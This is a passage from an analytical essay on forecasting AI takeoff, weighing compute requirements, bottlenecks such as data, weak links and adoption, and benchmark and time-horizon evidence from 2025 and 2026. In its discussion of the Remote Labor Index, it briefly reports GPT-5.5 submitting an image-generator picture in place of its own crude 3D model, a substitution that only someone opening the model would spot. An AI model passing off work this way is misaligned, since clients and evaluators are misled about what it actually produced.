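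Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. But they also think each point has been adding more than the last, and the average doesn't show this. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Even below the threshold, AI can speed up research considerably while companies keep adding chips and staff, but the acceleration would not continue if they stopped.

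Most other measurements from 2026 also show AI contributing more, though they measure different things:

- **Productivity.** Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.
- **Code.** Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- **Research decisions.** Anthropic compared the choices of human researchers and Claude at points in AI research projects. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
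- **Use of chips.** OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The research decisions bear most directly on the experiment bottleneck, because an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Lines of code are weaker evidence, since AI may write longer programs. The growth in chip use is also evidence, because OpenAI presumably expects more from the AI's work than from the experiments it could have run on those chips.

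In a METR experiment, running AI for longer helped much less. METR's agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement takes human contributors about $2,500 worth of work. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run on one task. If the pattern is general, a developer with a hundred million copies of such an AI would quickly use up the easy improvements and get little from the remaining copies. A more capable AI might keep finding improvements for longer, which is another reason to treat quality and quantity separately.

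Assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before full automation have a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Model covers the progression from automated coding to automated research taste, the judgement of what to try next, and then to an intelligence explosion. The December 2025 version (AI Futures, 2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. Much of the change came from assuming a smaller speedup before full automation.

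## Limits that more compute does not remove

Besides chips and algorithms, AI may need records of how people do a job, or months of trial and error in the outside world, before it can take the job over. The Full Takeoff Model includes neither, and Davidson lists data, training environments and deployment delays among its omissions. So if full automation requires little compute, AI might automate 20% of cognitive tasks early but still take a long time to automate the rest.

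How such a limit affects the link depends on when it takes hold. Suppose that, if computing power were the only constraint, AI could do 20% of tasks in year 1 and all of them in year 3 under a low requirement, and would reach the same points in years 5 and 9 under a high one. The table adds other limits to these two cases.

| Added limit | Low requirement: 20% and 100% | Takeoff | High requirement: 20% and 100% | Takeoff |
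|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Years 1 and 3 | 2 years | Years 5 and 9 | 4 years |
| Every task comes four years later | Years 5 and 7 | 2 years | Years 9 and 13 | 4 years |
| The last tasks take eight years of work after the 20% mark | Years 1 and 9 | 8 years | Years 5 and 13 | 8 years |
| The last tasks have to wait until year 12 | Years 1 and 12 | 11 years | Years 5 and 12 | 7 years |

A limit that delays every task equally makes AI arrive later but doesn't change the length of takeoff, so arrival date and takeoff speed remain linked. A limit that delays only the last tasks lengthens takeoff by as many years as it delays full automation. If those tasks take eight years of work, takeoff lasts eight years however much compute full automation requires. If they depend on something that won't happen before year 12, a low compute requirement even lengthens takeoff, because takeoff starts sooner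 and ends on the same date.

Early arrival and fast takeoff can still occur together. With the low compute requirement, full automation comes in year 3 after a two-year takeoff if the eight-year limit doesn't exist, and in year 9 after an eight-year takeoff if it does. A forecaster who is unsure whether the limit exists should therefore expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together, because the limit, rather than compute, would both delay arrival and slow takeoff.

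### Data for work that is hard to check

An AI can write a program, run the tests and learn from the result thousands of times without human help. Most office work doesn't allow this kind of practice. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, calls coding the perfect workflow for AI and says other knowledge work is ten times messier. To train AI on such work, a developer needs either good records of people doing it or a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with tasks and a way to score them.

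Both are scarce for much skilled work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the case for slow progress, points out that firms keep much of their valuable knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest, such as how a particular office handles a difficult client. Privacy rules make more of it unavailable.

Data is also the first of five reasons that Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives to expect later dates than Davidson's. Kannegieter feared that the supply would get worse as well as run short. AI-written text was filling the web, and a model that learns from other models' output may lose detail. Publishers were also withdrawing their archives. He thought health care, 18% of the US economy, might resist automation longest because its professional bodies are strong enough to keep their data out of training.

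Some of this now looks wrong. He cited a projection that high-quality text might run out by 2026, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that data can support the current growth of AI until 2030. He also argued that language models lacked abstract reasoning and would need a breakthrough to get it. At the time, the best program solved 31% of a well-known set of visual puzzles, while people solved 84%. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), an account of Stanford's yearly AI Index, reports that two years later models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still couldn't reliably tell the time.

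Kannegieter's point about unrecorded expertise has held up better. A reader thought the world already had more data than it needed, and he replied that robotics and specialised knowledge were exceptions. He accepted that AI-generated data could help, but wanted evidence that it would stay true to the real world and keep the right mix of common and rare cases.

Developers will presumably automate the work with plentiful data first, so a data shortage should affect mostly the tasks beyond the 20% mark. That lengthens takeoff and postpones full automation, and the compute requirement has little to do with how long the shortage lasts. Takeoff speed also depends on how developers end the shortage. If they have to collect records one profession at a time, takeoff will be slow and fairly even. If AI learns to build its own training environments, or to learn a job from a few examples, it could automate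 many of the remaining tasks at almost the same time, and a slow takeoff would end quickly. According to Second Thoughts, this could happen if an AI that becomes superhuman at coding picks up general skills, such as planning and checking its own work, that let it learn other jobs with little feedback.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Economists have a different reason for expecting slow change. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Productivity hasn't risen in proportion, and the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones's explanation is that production works like a chain, and the tasks nobody has improved are weak links that limit total output.

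Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of output, and nothing else changes. Then:

output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. Davidson expresses the same property with a different parameter, ρ, and his best guess of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of about 0.67.

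About two-thirds of output goes to labour. If half of that pays for cognitive work, s is a third. Infinitely productive AI would then raise output by a little under a fifth with Jones and Tonetti's value of σ, and more than double it with Davidson's. The formula assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by almost half, even with a σ of 0.3.

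A small share of tasks that only people can do can also limit growth permanently. If people always had to do 5% of tasks and machines did everything else without limit, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at that 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

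They simulated growth over the coming decades. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, provided that every essential task can eventually be automated. The history behind these simulations supports weak links. They estimate that private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. But they asked ChatGPT when firms automated each task, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they describe the results as preliminary.

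The cap on output does much less to limit AI's abilities. Kannegieter thinks automation will raise output perhaps 1.5-fold where Davidson's model assumes a doubling, and expects dramatic consequences because output funds the next round of investment. But a developer spending a fixed share of output would have 25% less money, a loss of about 0.12 orders of magnitude of training compute. At the current growth rate of effective compute, that is a delay of five or six weeks. If spending had levelled off and algorithmic progress had slowed too, the delay would be about five months. Repeated losses would add up over a long takeoff, but they wouldn't lengthen it from three years to thirty.

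Weak links within research itself could matter more. With half of all research tasks automated, research can go at most 2.7 times as fast if σ is 0.3, compared with eight times at Davidson's value. The minimum speedup is twofold in both cases, and Davidson's guesses about AI research are close enough to that minimum to fit within the narrower range. The lower σ therefore rules out some very fast takeoffs but has little effect on the typical one.

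Full automation literally means automating essentially all cognitive tasks, so a few that are hard to automate lengthen takeoff. If AI did 95% of the work by 2032 and the last few percent took until 2050, takeoff would be long and arrival late, no matter how little compute the first 95% needed. Most people would probably still say that AI had transformed the economy well before 2050.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will limit growth after 2030 but expects few of them to involve human labour. Energy is a more likely one. Bayesian Investor concedes that care for people with dementia may resist automation, but argues that building more factories does not require it. This points to a real weakness in the formula, which treats every task as essential to all output. Industries that make chips, robots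 and power stations could grow very fast while total output, which includes nursing and kindergartens, grew slowly. The weak links that matter for the growth of AI's abilities are the ones in those industries.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree mostly because they differ in how seriously they take such bottlenecks. He quotes economists' estimates of output 4% higher by 2040, whereas some AI executives expect large effects within a few years.

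### Work that can't be hurried

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took about two decades to develop. Second Thoughts attributes the difference to testing, since AlphaZero played its games inside a computer, while developers had to test each new version of a driving system on real roads.

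More chips shorten training on long projects only up to a point. Suppose AI has to learn to run projects whose results take a year to show. With enough computing power, a developer can start a million such projects at once, which provides plenty of experience. But if the AI needs five rounds, each building on what it learned in the last, the training takes five years. Simulation can shorten the parts of a project that happen on a computer, because AI can do a month of typing in a day or two, but it can't speed up a customer's decision or the growth of a cell culture. Society also restricts experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts, think it should continue to.

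Slow feedback tends to strengthen the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. In Cotra's framework, tasks that give feedback only after months need far more training compute, and they also take more calendar time to learn. If full automation depends on such tasks, the compute requirement is high and the final steps toward full automation are slow. If AI can learn everything it needs from short tasks, it avoids both the higher requirement and the slow final steps.

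Physical work matters here mainly because research depends on it. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, looks at 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judges that only six need only abstract reasoning. Just one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve physical work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs, so automation will spread through ordinary work before it transforms science. They expect people to lose their jobs to AI gradually, over several years or even decades.

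If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI helps research less early in takeoff, which delays full automation and makes takeoff longer. But their argument is much stronger for medicine than for AI research. Improving an algorithm doesn't require physical samples such as tissue, and the forecasts already count the building of data centres and chip factories as a limit on compute. Their better objection to AI research being automated early is that researchers also need to manage long projects and work with other people, and an AI with those abilities would be useful almost anywhere.

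Some research is slow because people duplicate each other's work. Davidson's model includes a penalty for this, and Kannegieter thinks it should be much larger for AI, where rival companies and governments keep secrets and pursue the same goals. Increasing the penalty this way delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess scenario. A commenter who tried the same change with other settings got a delay of two or three years. The commenter also questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI at all, since an AI that does half of a researcher's work makes that person faster without adding anyone to duplicate the effort. Another reader pointed out that AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly. Duplicated work slows progress both before and after the 20% mark, so it should delay arrival and lengthen takeoff however much compute full automation requires.

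Long takeoffs also leave more time for outside events to interrupt them. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, would cause a delay of about 20 months, and the forecasts he cites put the chance of an invasion at 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. An invasion would probably not interrupt a takeoff that ends in 2029, but it might well interrupt one that runs from 2030 to 2037. Such interruptions make late takeoffs longer on average, even when the causes are unrelated to AI.

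### Adoption, rules and reorganisation

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each of these four steps has its own speed limit. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though everyone involved knows the harm the delay does.

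A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that impacts will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Much of the evidence for this is about how little people use the AI they already have. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Products that do well in testing can also fail in use. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

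Figures from 2026 show wider use of AI but not yet a reorganised economy. VentureBeat reports that 88% of enterprises had adopted AI, but that figure includes both firms with one chatbot and firms that have rebuilt their work around AI. Agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, still failed about one attempt in three on structured benchmarks, and at that rate a firm has to check everything they do.

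Price is unlikely to limit firms' use of AI for long. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity or computing ever fell. Official statistics may understate AI's effect on output. Epoch AI calculates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country, and that this error could reach two points by 2028. But the missing output comes from selling equipment for AI, so it is little guide to how much more other firms produce by using AI.

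Second Thoughts gives two likely replies from people who expect faster change. The first is that firms had to reorganize around earlier machines, whereas a capable enough AI could fit into existing jobs. The second is that if established firms hesitate, start-ups or lightly regulated countries could overtake them, as Uber overtook the taxi companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and warns that superintelligent AI could bring tremendous changes. A commenter on Kannegieter's review expected that owners of recently built factories and their workers would both lose from automation, and that together they could lobby very effectively against it.

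Most adoption delays don't directly affect arrival date or takeoff length as Davidson defines them, because his definitions depend on what a determined firm could do within a year, whether or not any firm does it. These delays instead lengthen the time between when AI could do a task and when it has an effect. But if even a determined firm would need several years to adapt, the task doesn't yet count as one AI can do, and the milestones come later.

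Slow adoption could still hold back AI's abilities indirectly, by leaving less revenue to pay for the next training run. Narayanan also argues, in his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption limits the speed of invention, because developers learn what to fix from people who use their products. If most progress depended on that feedback, each round of improvement would have to wait for customers, and takeoff would start and end later.

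Slow adoption seems likely in hospitals and courts, and least likely in AI research, where the developer and the customer are the same company. OpenAI needed no one's permission to give coding AI far more of its research compute. So takeoff in AI research could be fast even if adoption elsewhere is slow, and a forecaster can't infer the speed of one from the other.

Davidson's personal estimates, which allow for such delays, differ from his simulations mainly for the slowest takeoffs. For the economy as a whole, the simulations give a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 12.5 years, while his personal estimate gives a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20. His median stays at about three years. He evidently thinks these delays make a very slow takeoff more likely but don't guarantee one.

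### Very short timelines and a slow transformation

Many people now expect human-level AI within a few years but don't expect it to change the world very quickly. Ajeya Cotra suspects this combination explains why people who seem to agree about when such AI will come disagree so sharply about how dangerous it is (*Not all short timelines are created equal*, Planned Obsolescence).

She measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would they then make in each calendar year? Cotra sketches three answers:

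- **Centuries within months.** AI first improves itself on existing computers until it is far beyond human ability, with little visible change outside. It then invents in weeks or months what would have taken people hundreds of years.
- **A few years to an unrecognisable world.** AI still speeds up its own development, but only as machines take over the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. People outside the AI companies see the change coming.
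- **Hardly any change of pace.** Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely makes up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened, and the economy goes on growing by about 2% a year.

She attributes the last answer to most sceptics. It is more compatible with Davidson's forecast than it seems, because the period she considers starts roughly when his takeoff ends. Someone could accept that AI will go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in two years and still think that factories, laboratories and governments will need decades to make use of it.

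Part of the disagreement may come from how people define AGI. Cotra thinks that people who expect it in a year or two often mean AI that falls well short of doing everything a professional can do. The long wait they forecast between AGI and a transformed world then includes some of the years in which AI is still learning the rest of the work. If they counted from the point where AI can do all of it, the wait would start later and be shorter.

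Her three answers all assume a 2028 start to make them easier to compare, but she says in a footnote that in reality a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start. Arrival and takeoff are therefore also linked on a measure that doesn't involve percentages of tasks, presumably because whatever slows AI down after 2028 would also have slowed it down before.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first answer even if AI learned to improve itself. They argue that the bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so a better technical design can't remove them. They say this is why their essay barely discusses self-improvement, which Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, treats as the central question. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. This matters because much of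 their evidence comes from tools that need human supervision, and an AI that could reorganise a firm by itself would remove one of the main causes of delay.

Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its risks arrive sooner. AI has to strengthen nearly every link in the chain to make the economy grow much faster, but breaking a single link can be enough to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it could run a hospital.

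## What today's partial automation implies about the requirement

Cotra and Davidson estimated the full-automation requirement from brains and evolution because the AI of their time did too little of the economy's work to be much of a guide. AI now does enough to allow a more direct estimate. It needs three numbers: the effective compute of the best current model, E; the share of cognitive tasks that model can do, x; and the number of orders of magnitude between AI that can do that share and AI that can do everything, D(x). Then:

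log₁₀(R) = log₁₀(E) + D(x)

Forecasters can estimate E and x from existing AI, but D(x) is an assumption about work that no AI can do yet. In the Full Takeoff Model, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes about two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes about four, so D(1%) is six and D(20%) is four. To fill in the rest of the curve, suppose that each doubling of the share between 1% and 20% takes the same increase in effective compute, which works out to about threefold, and that above 20% the share rises evenly with each order of magnitude.

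### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

In early 2025, an update of the Full Takeoff Model applied this method to the AI of late 2024. The update was mainly about "crunch time", the years from when society becomes aware of advanced AI until full automation.

For E, the update started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose size and training data are public. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ after allowing for better algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such figures, so the update relied on guesses of their models' sizes, based on the prices they charged. That gave about 10²⁷ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and half as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are FLOP with 2022 algorithms, the base year on the model's website. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same amounts are about nine times larger in 2020 FLOP.

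The update set x at 2.5% of AI research tasks. Part of the evidence was a METR test in which the best models of late 2024 did as well as human researchers given about four hours. The author also considered what such help would be worth. A researcher with a $500,000 salary might pay $500 a month for AI tools, a little over 1% of that salary.

On the curve above, D(2.5%) is 5.4, so the requirement is 10^(27 + 5.4), or about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. The model's default was 10³⁶. The answer isn't very sensitive to x. If AI could do only 1% of research tasks, the requirement would be 10³³, and if it could do 10%, about 3 × 10³¹.

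The update also gave the model newer data, which showed that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold. The update describes this as five times faster, but how soon developers reach a target depends on growth in orders of magnitude, which is 1.1 a year instead of 0.4.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
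| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster compute growth alone moves the arrival date about five years earlier, and the lower compute requirement alone moves it eight years earlier. Together they move it only about eleven years, because each order of magnitude cut from the requirement saves less time when compute grows faster. The author considered the new growth data uncontroversial and the lower requirement debatable.

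Takeoff also became shorter. In the original model, AI reaches the 20% mark in 2036 and crunch time lasts four years, compared with 2026 and two to three years in the updated model. Early arrival and fast takeoff go together here, as they do in Davidson's simulations, but growth changed along with the requirement, so the lower requirement doesn't explain the whole difference.

The author then worked through three scenarios in a spreadsheet, leaving out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation.

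| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks AI could do in late 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Requirement (2022 algorithms) | about 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 10³⁵ |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | No slowdown | Modest slowdown | Both slow to 1.5-fold a year |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2028 | 2035 or 2036 |

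The aggressive requirement comes from shrinking the whole curve proportionally. The scenarios differ by almost five orders of magnitude, mostly because of the assumed gap and less because of disagreement about what AI could do in 2024.

### How the forecasts have done

In the central scenario, AI could do about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. Nobody measures that share directly, but some of the other predictions are easier to check.

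The update predicted that agents in 2025 would be starting to work but still expensive, short of context and brittle, which was about right. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, and saw no very large jumps. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the leading model on METR's tests at the start of 2026 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours.

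For 2026, the update predicted a surge of investment and AI that people would trust to write strong first drafts of important work. Investment has since surged to nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. The author had expected a 2027 training run to need a data centre costing about $10 billion, but later agreed with a reader that this was too low. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This fits a share of 20%, but fits 10% or 40% about as well.

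The update's clearest miss was its forecast that AI's help would leave the pace of research almost unchanged through 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress there had already roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup is due to AI.

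The other two scenarios have been less accurate. In the aggressive one, AI would be doing every cognitive task by now, and in the conservative one, it wouldn't speed up research significantly until the early 2030s.

### What the tests of 2026 measure

To re-estimate the requirement using current AI, a forecaster needs a new value of x, the share of tasks, weighted by pay, that AI could readily automate in Davidson's sense. No test measures this share, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three that come closer than most.

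| Test | Work | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly design, video and other visual work | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

A forecaster who took any one of these scores as x could have concluded that takeoff hadn't started or that it was mostly over.

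The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic tasks, since freelancers had already done them all for paying clients. The score is the share of projects where human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By the summer of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for the company's newest model. The three other models scored in the same table got 18% to 21%.

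Better testing explains some of that rise. In the first tests, agents had one hour for each project and little of the right software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later setup that gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $50 to $150 a project, and a second AI that criticises the work until it approves it. An agent working under those conditions in 2025 would presumably have scored higher than 2.5%.

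The index also covers a narrow part of the economy, because it is limited to projects whose results a judge can see or hear. And a success rate of 41% doesn't let a client hand over 41% of the work unless the client can tell which projects will succeed, and that can be hard. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model, and only someone who opened the model would have noticed. An automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%.

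GDPval has much broader coverage. OpenAI picked occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, and had experts write tasks for each. Experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's, and judged the AI's better in 60% of cases and equal in 14%. But the instructions contain nearly everything the worker needs, and they don't change partway through the task. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly on such tests, people would keep their jobs and spend more of their day delegating and checking work.

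In one respect, these tests may understate what AI can do. Davidson's definition gives a firm a year to adapt its work to the AI, while the client in a test does nothing to prepare for the agent.

### Long tasks and real work

METR's time horizons measure how difficult a task AI can do, not how many tasks it can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new set of METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Cotra had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

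The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

An AI with a week-long time horizon still can't replace a worker for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task's length is the time it takes people new to the project, who are much slower than someone who works on it every day. Most of the tasks are in software, with clear goals that a program can check. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

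The November tests included some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies show how large the difference can be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, a difference of 133 and 177 times. Critics replied that some of those tasks may have been impossible, which could explain part of the difference but probably not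 all of it. Epoch AI found something similar on a smaller scale when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Usage data avoid the artificiality of tests, but they measure adoption as much as ability. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. Its March edition (Anthropic, 2026) found that uses had become more varied, that coding was moving from conversations to more automated workflows, and that the average conversation involved slightly lower-paid work than before. Experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed at them, which suggests that less experienced users leave some of Claude's ability unused. But the index only describes how Claude's users divide their use among tasks. It doesn't measure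 what fraction of the world's work they have handed over, and it omits tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried.

AI companies' sales give a rough minimum for the value of the work AI does. The 20% mark corresponds to about $10 trillion of work a year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 was 0.3% of that. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for, and other companies sell it too, but actual use was clearly far below the 20% mark.

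### A higher share for AI research

Evidence from AI research suggests a much larger share. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power and researchers' work matter equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' output by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because discoveries are getting harder. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI has multiplied their output by about 12.

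Under Davidson's formula for research output, a tenfold gain means AI is doing 90% of tasks if it only keeps pace with people on the tasks it takes over, or 54% if it does an unlimited amount of work on them. Both figures are far above the 20% that the 2025 update predicted for the end of 2026.

That is hard to reconcile with people at OpenAI still setting priorities and judging results, or with horizons of 12 minutes. Cotra's figure relies on several rough steps, and at the low end of METR's range the share would be much smaller. AI may also have taken over most of the hours in AI research but few of the decisions. Davidson weights tasks by pay, and researchers' pay probably reflects their decisions more than the time they spend typing.

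### From the share to a range

The estimate of the requirement now takes three steps.

1. **Effective compute.** The training run for Anthropic's Mythos probably took about 10²⁷ physical FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that is about 7 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. Growing the 2025 update's figure at the recent rate and converting it to 2020 FLOP gives about 10³⁰, which is the figure used below.
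2. **Share of tasks.** For the whole economy, 5% to 20% seems the most defensible reading of the evidence. AI does well on large amounts of tidy, self-contained work, but firms still can't hand over most jobs that depend on context or judgement.
3. **Distance to full automation.** The table uses Davidson's curve and the narrower and wider versions from the 2025 scenarios.

| Share AI can do now | 4.5 orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | 6 | 8 |
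|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁸ |
| 5% | 5 × 10³³ | 8 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| 20% | 10³³ | 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 50% | 8 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10³³ |

A share of 5% to 20% implies a requirement between 10³³ and 4 × 10³⁶, and Davidson's own curve gives 10³⁴ to 10³⁵. The evidence from AI research suggests a lower requirement. If AI can do 54% to 90% of research tasks, automating research requires between 3 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³². If the rest of the economy needs ten times more, full automation requires between 3 × 10³¹ and 2 × 10³³.

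A reasonable overall range is therefore about 10³² to 10³⁶, with the middle around 10³⁴. Davidson's median of 10³⁶ is at the top of this range, and the 2025 update's estimate of about 2 × 10³³ in 2020 FLOP is in the lower half.

Effective compute is uncertain. The Mythos run would be worth 6 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP if algorithmic progress were twofold a year, and 5 × 10³¹ if it were sixfold. Every entry in the table would move by the same factor. This uncertainty matters less for dates, because the wait for full automation depends on the distance D(x), and an error in E moves the starting point and the target together. On Davidson's curve, a share of 5% leaves 4.9 orders of magnitude to go, which would take about five years at the recent growth rate if AI gave no further help. A share of 20% leaves four orders of magnitude.

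### The same observation fits a wider gap

When AI can do more than a forecaster expected at a given level of effective compute, full automation may require less compute than the forecaster thought. Alternatively, the easy tasks may have been easier than expected, while the hardest tasks are as hard as expected. The 2025 update assumed the first explanation by lowering the requirement for full automation and keeping the gap between the easy tasks and full automation fixed.

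The update could instead have kept the requirement at 10³⁶, which would leave nine orders of magnitude to go, rather than 5.4, if AI could do 2.5% of research tasks at 10²⁷. Stretching the whole curve to fit widens the gap between 20% and 100% from four orders of magnitude to 6.7, which is still within the range Davidson finds plausible. At 12-fold growth a year, and without help from AI, crossing that gap takes a little over six years instead of under four. The 2.5% observation is therefore as compatible with a later arrival and a long takeoff as with the update's early arrival and short takeoff, and the choice between them depends on the assumed curve.

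The requirement also depends on the lower part of the curve. If the distance from 1% to 20% were four orders of magnitude, which is closer to Davidson's view, rather than two, the update's requirement would rise from about 2 × 10³² to 6 × 10³³.

The update also used the share of AI research tasks that AI could do to estimate the requirement for the whole economy. In Davidson's framework, AI research is easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI that could do 2.5% of AI research tasks could do less than 2.5% of all tasks, and the requirement for the economy should be higher than estimated. The author expected AI's early help with research, which the scenarios left out, to partly offset this.

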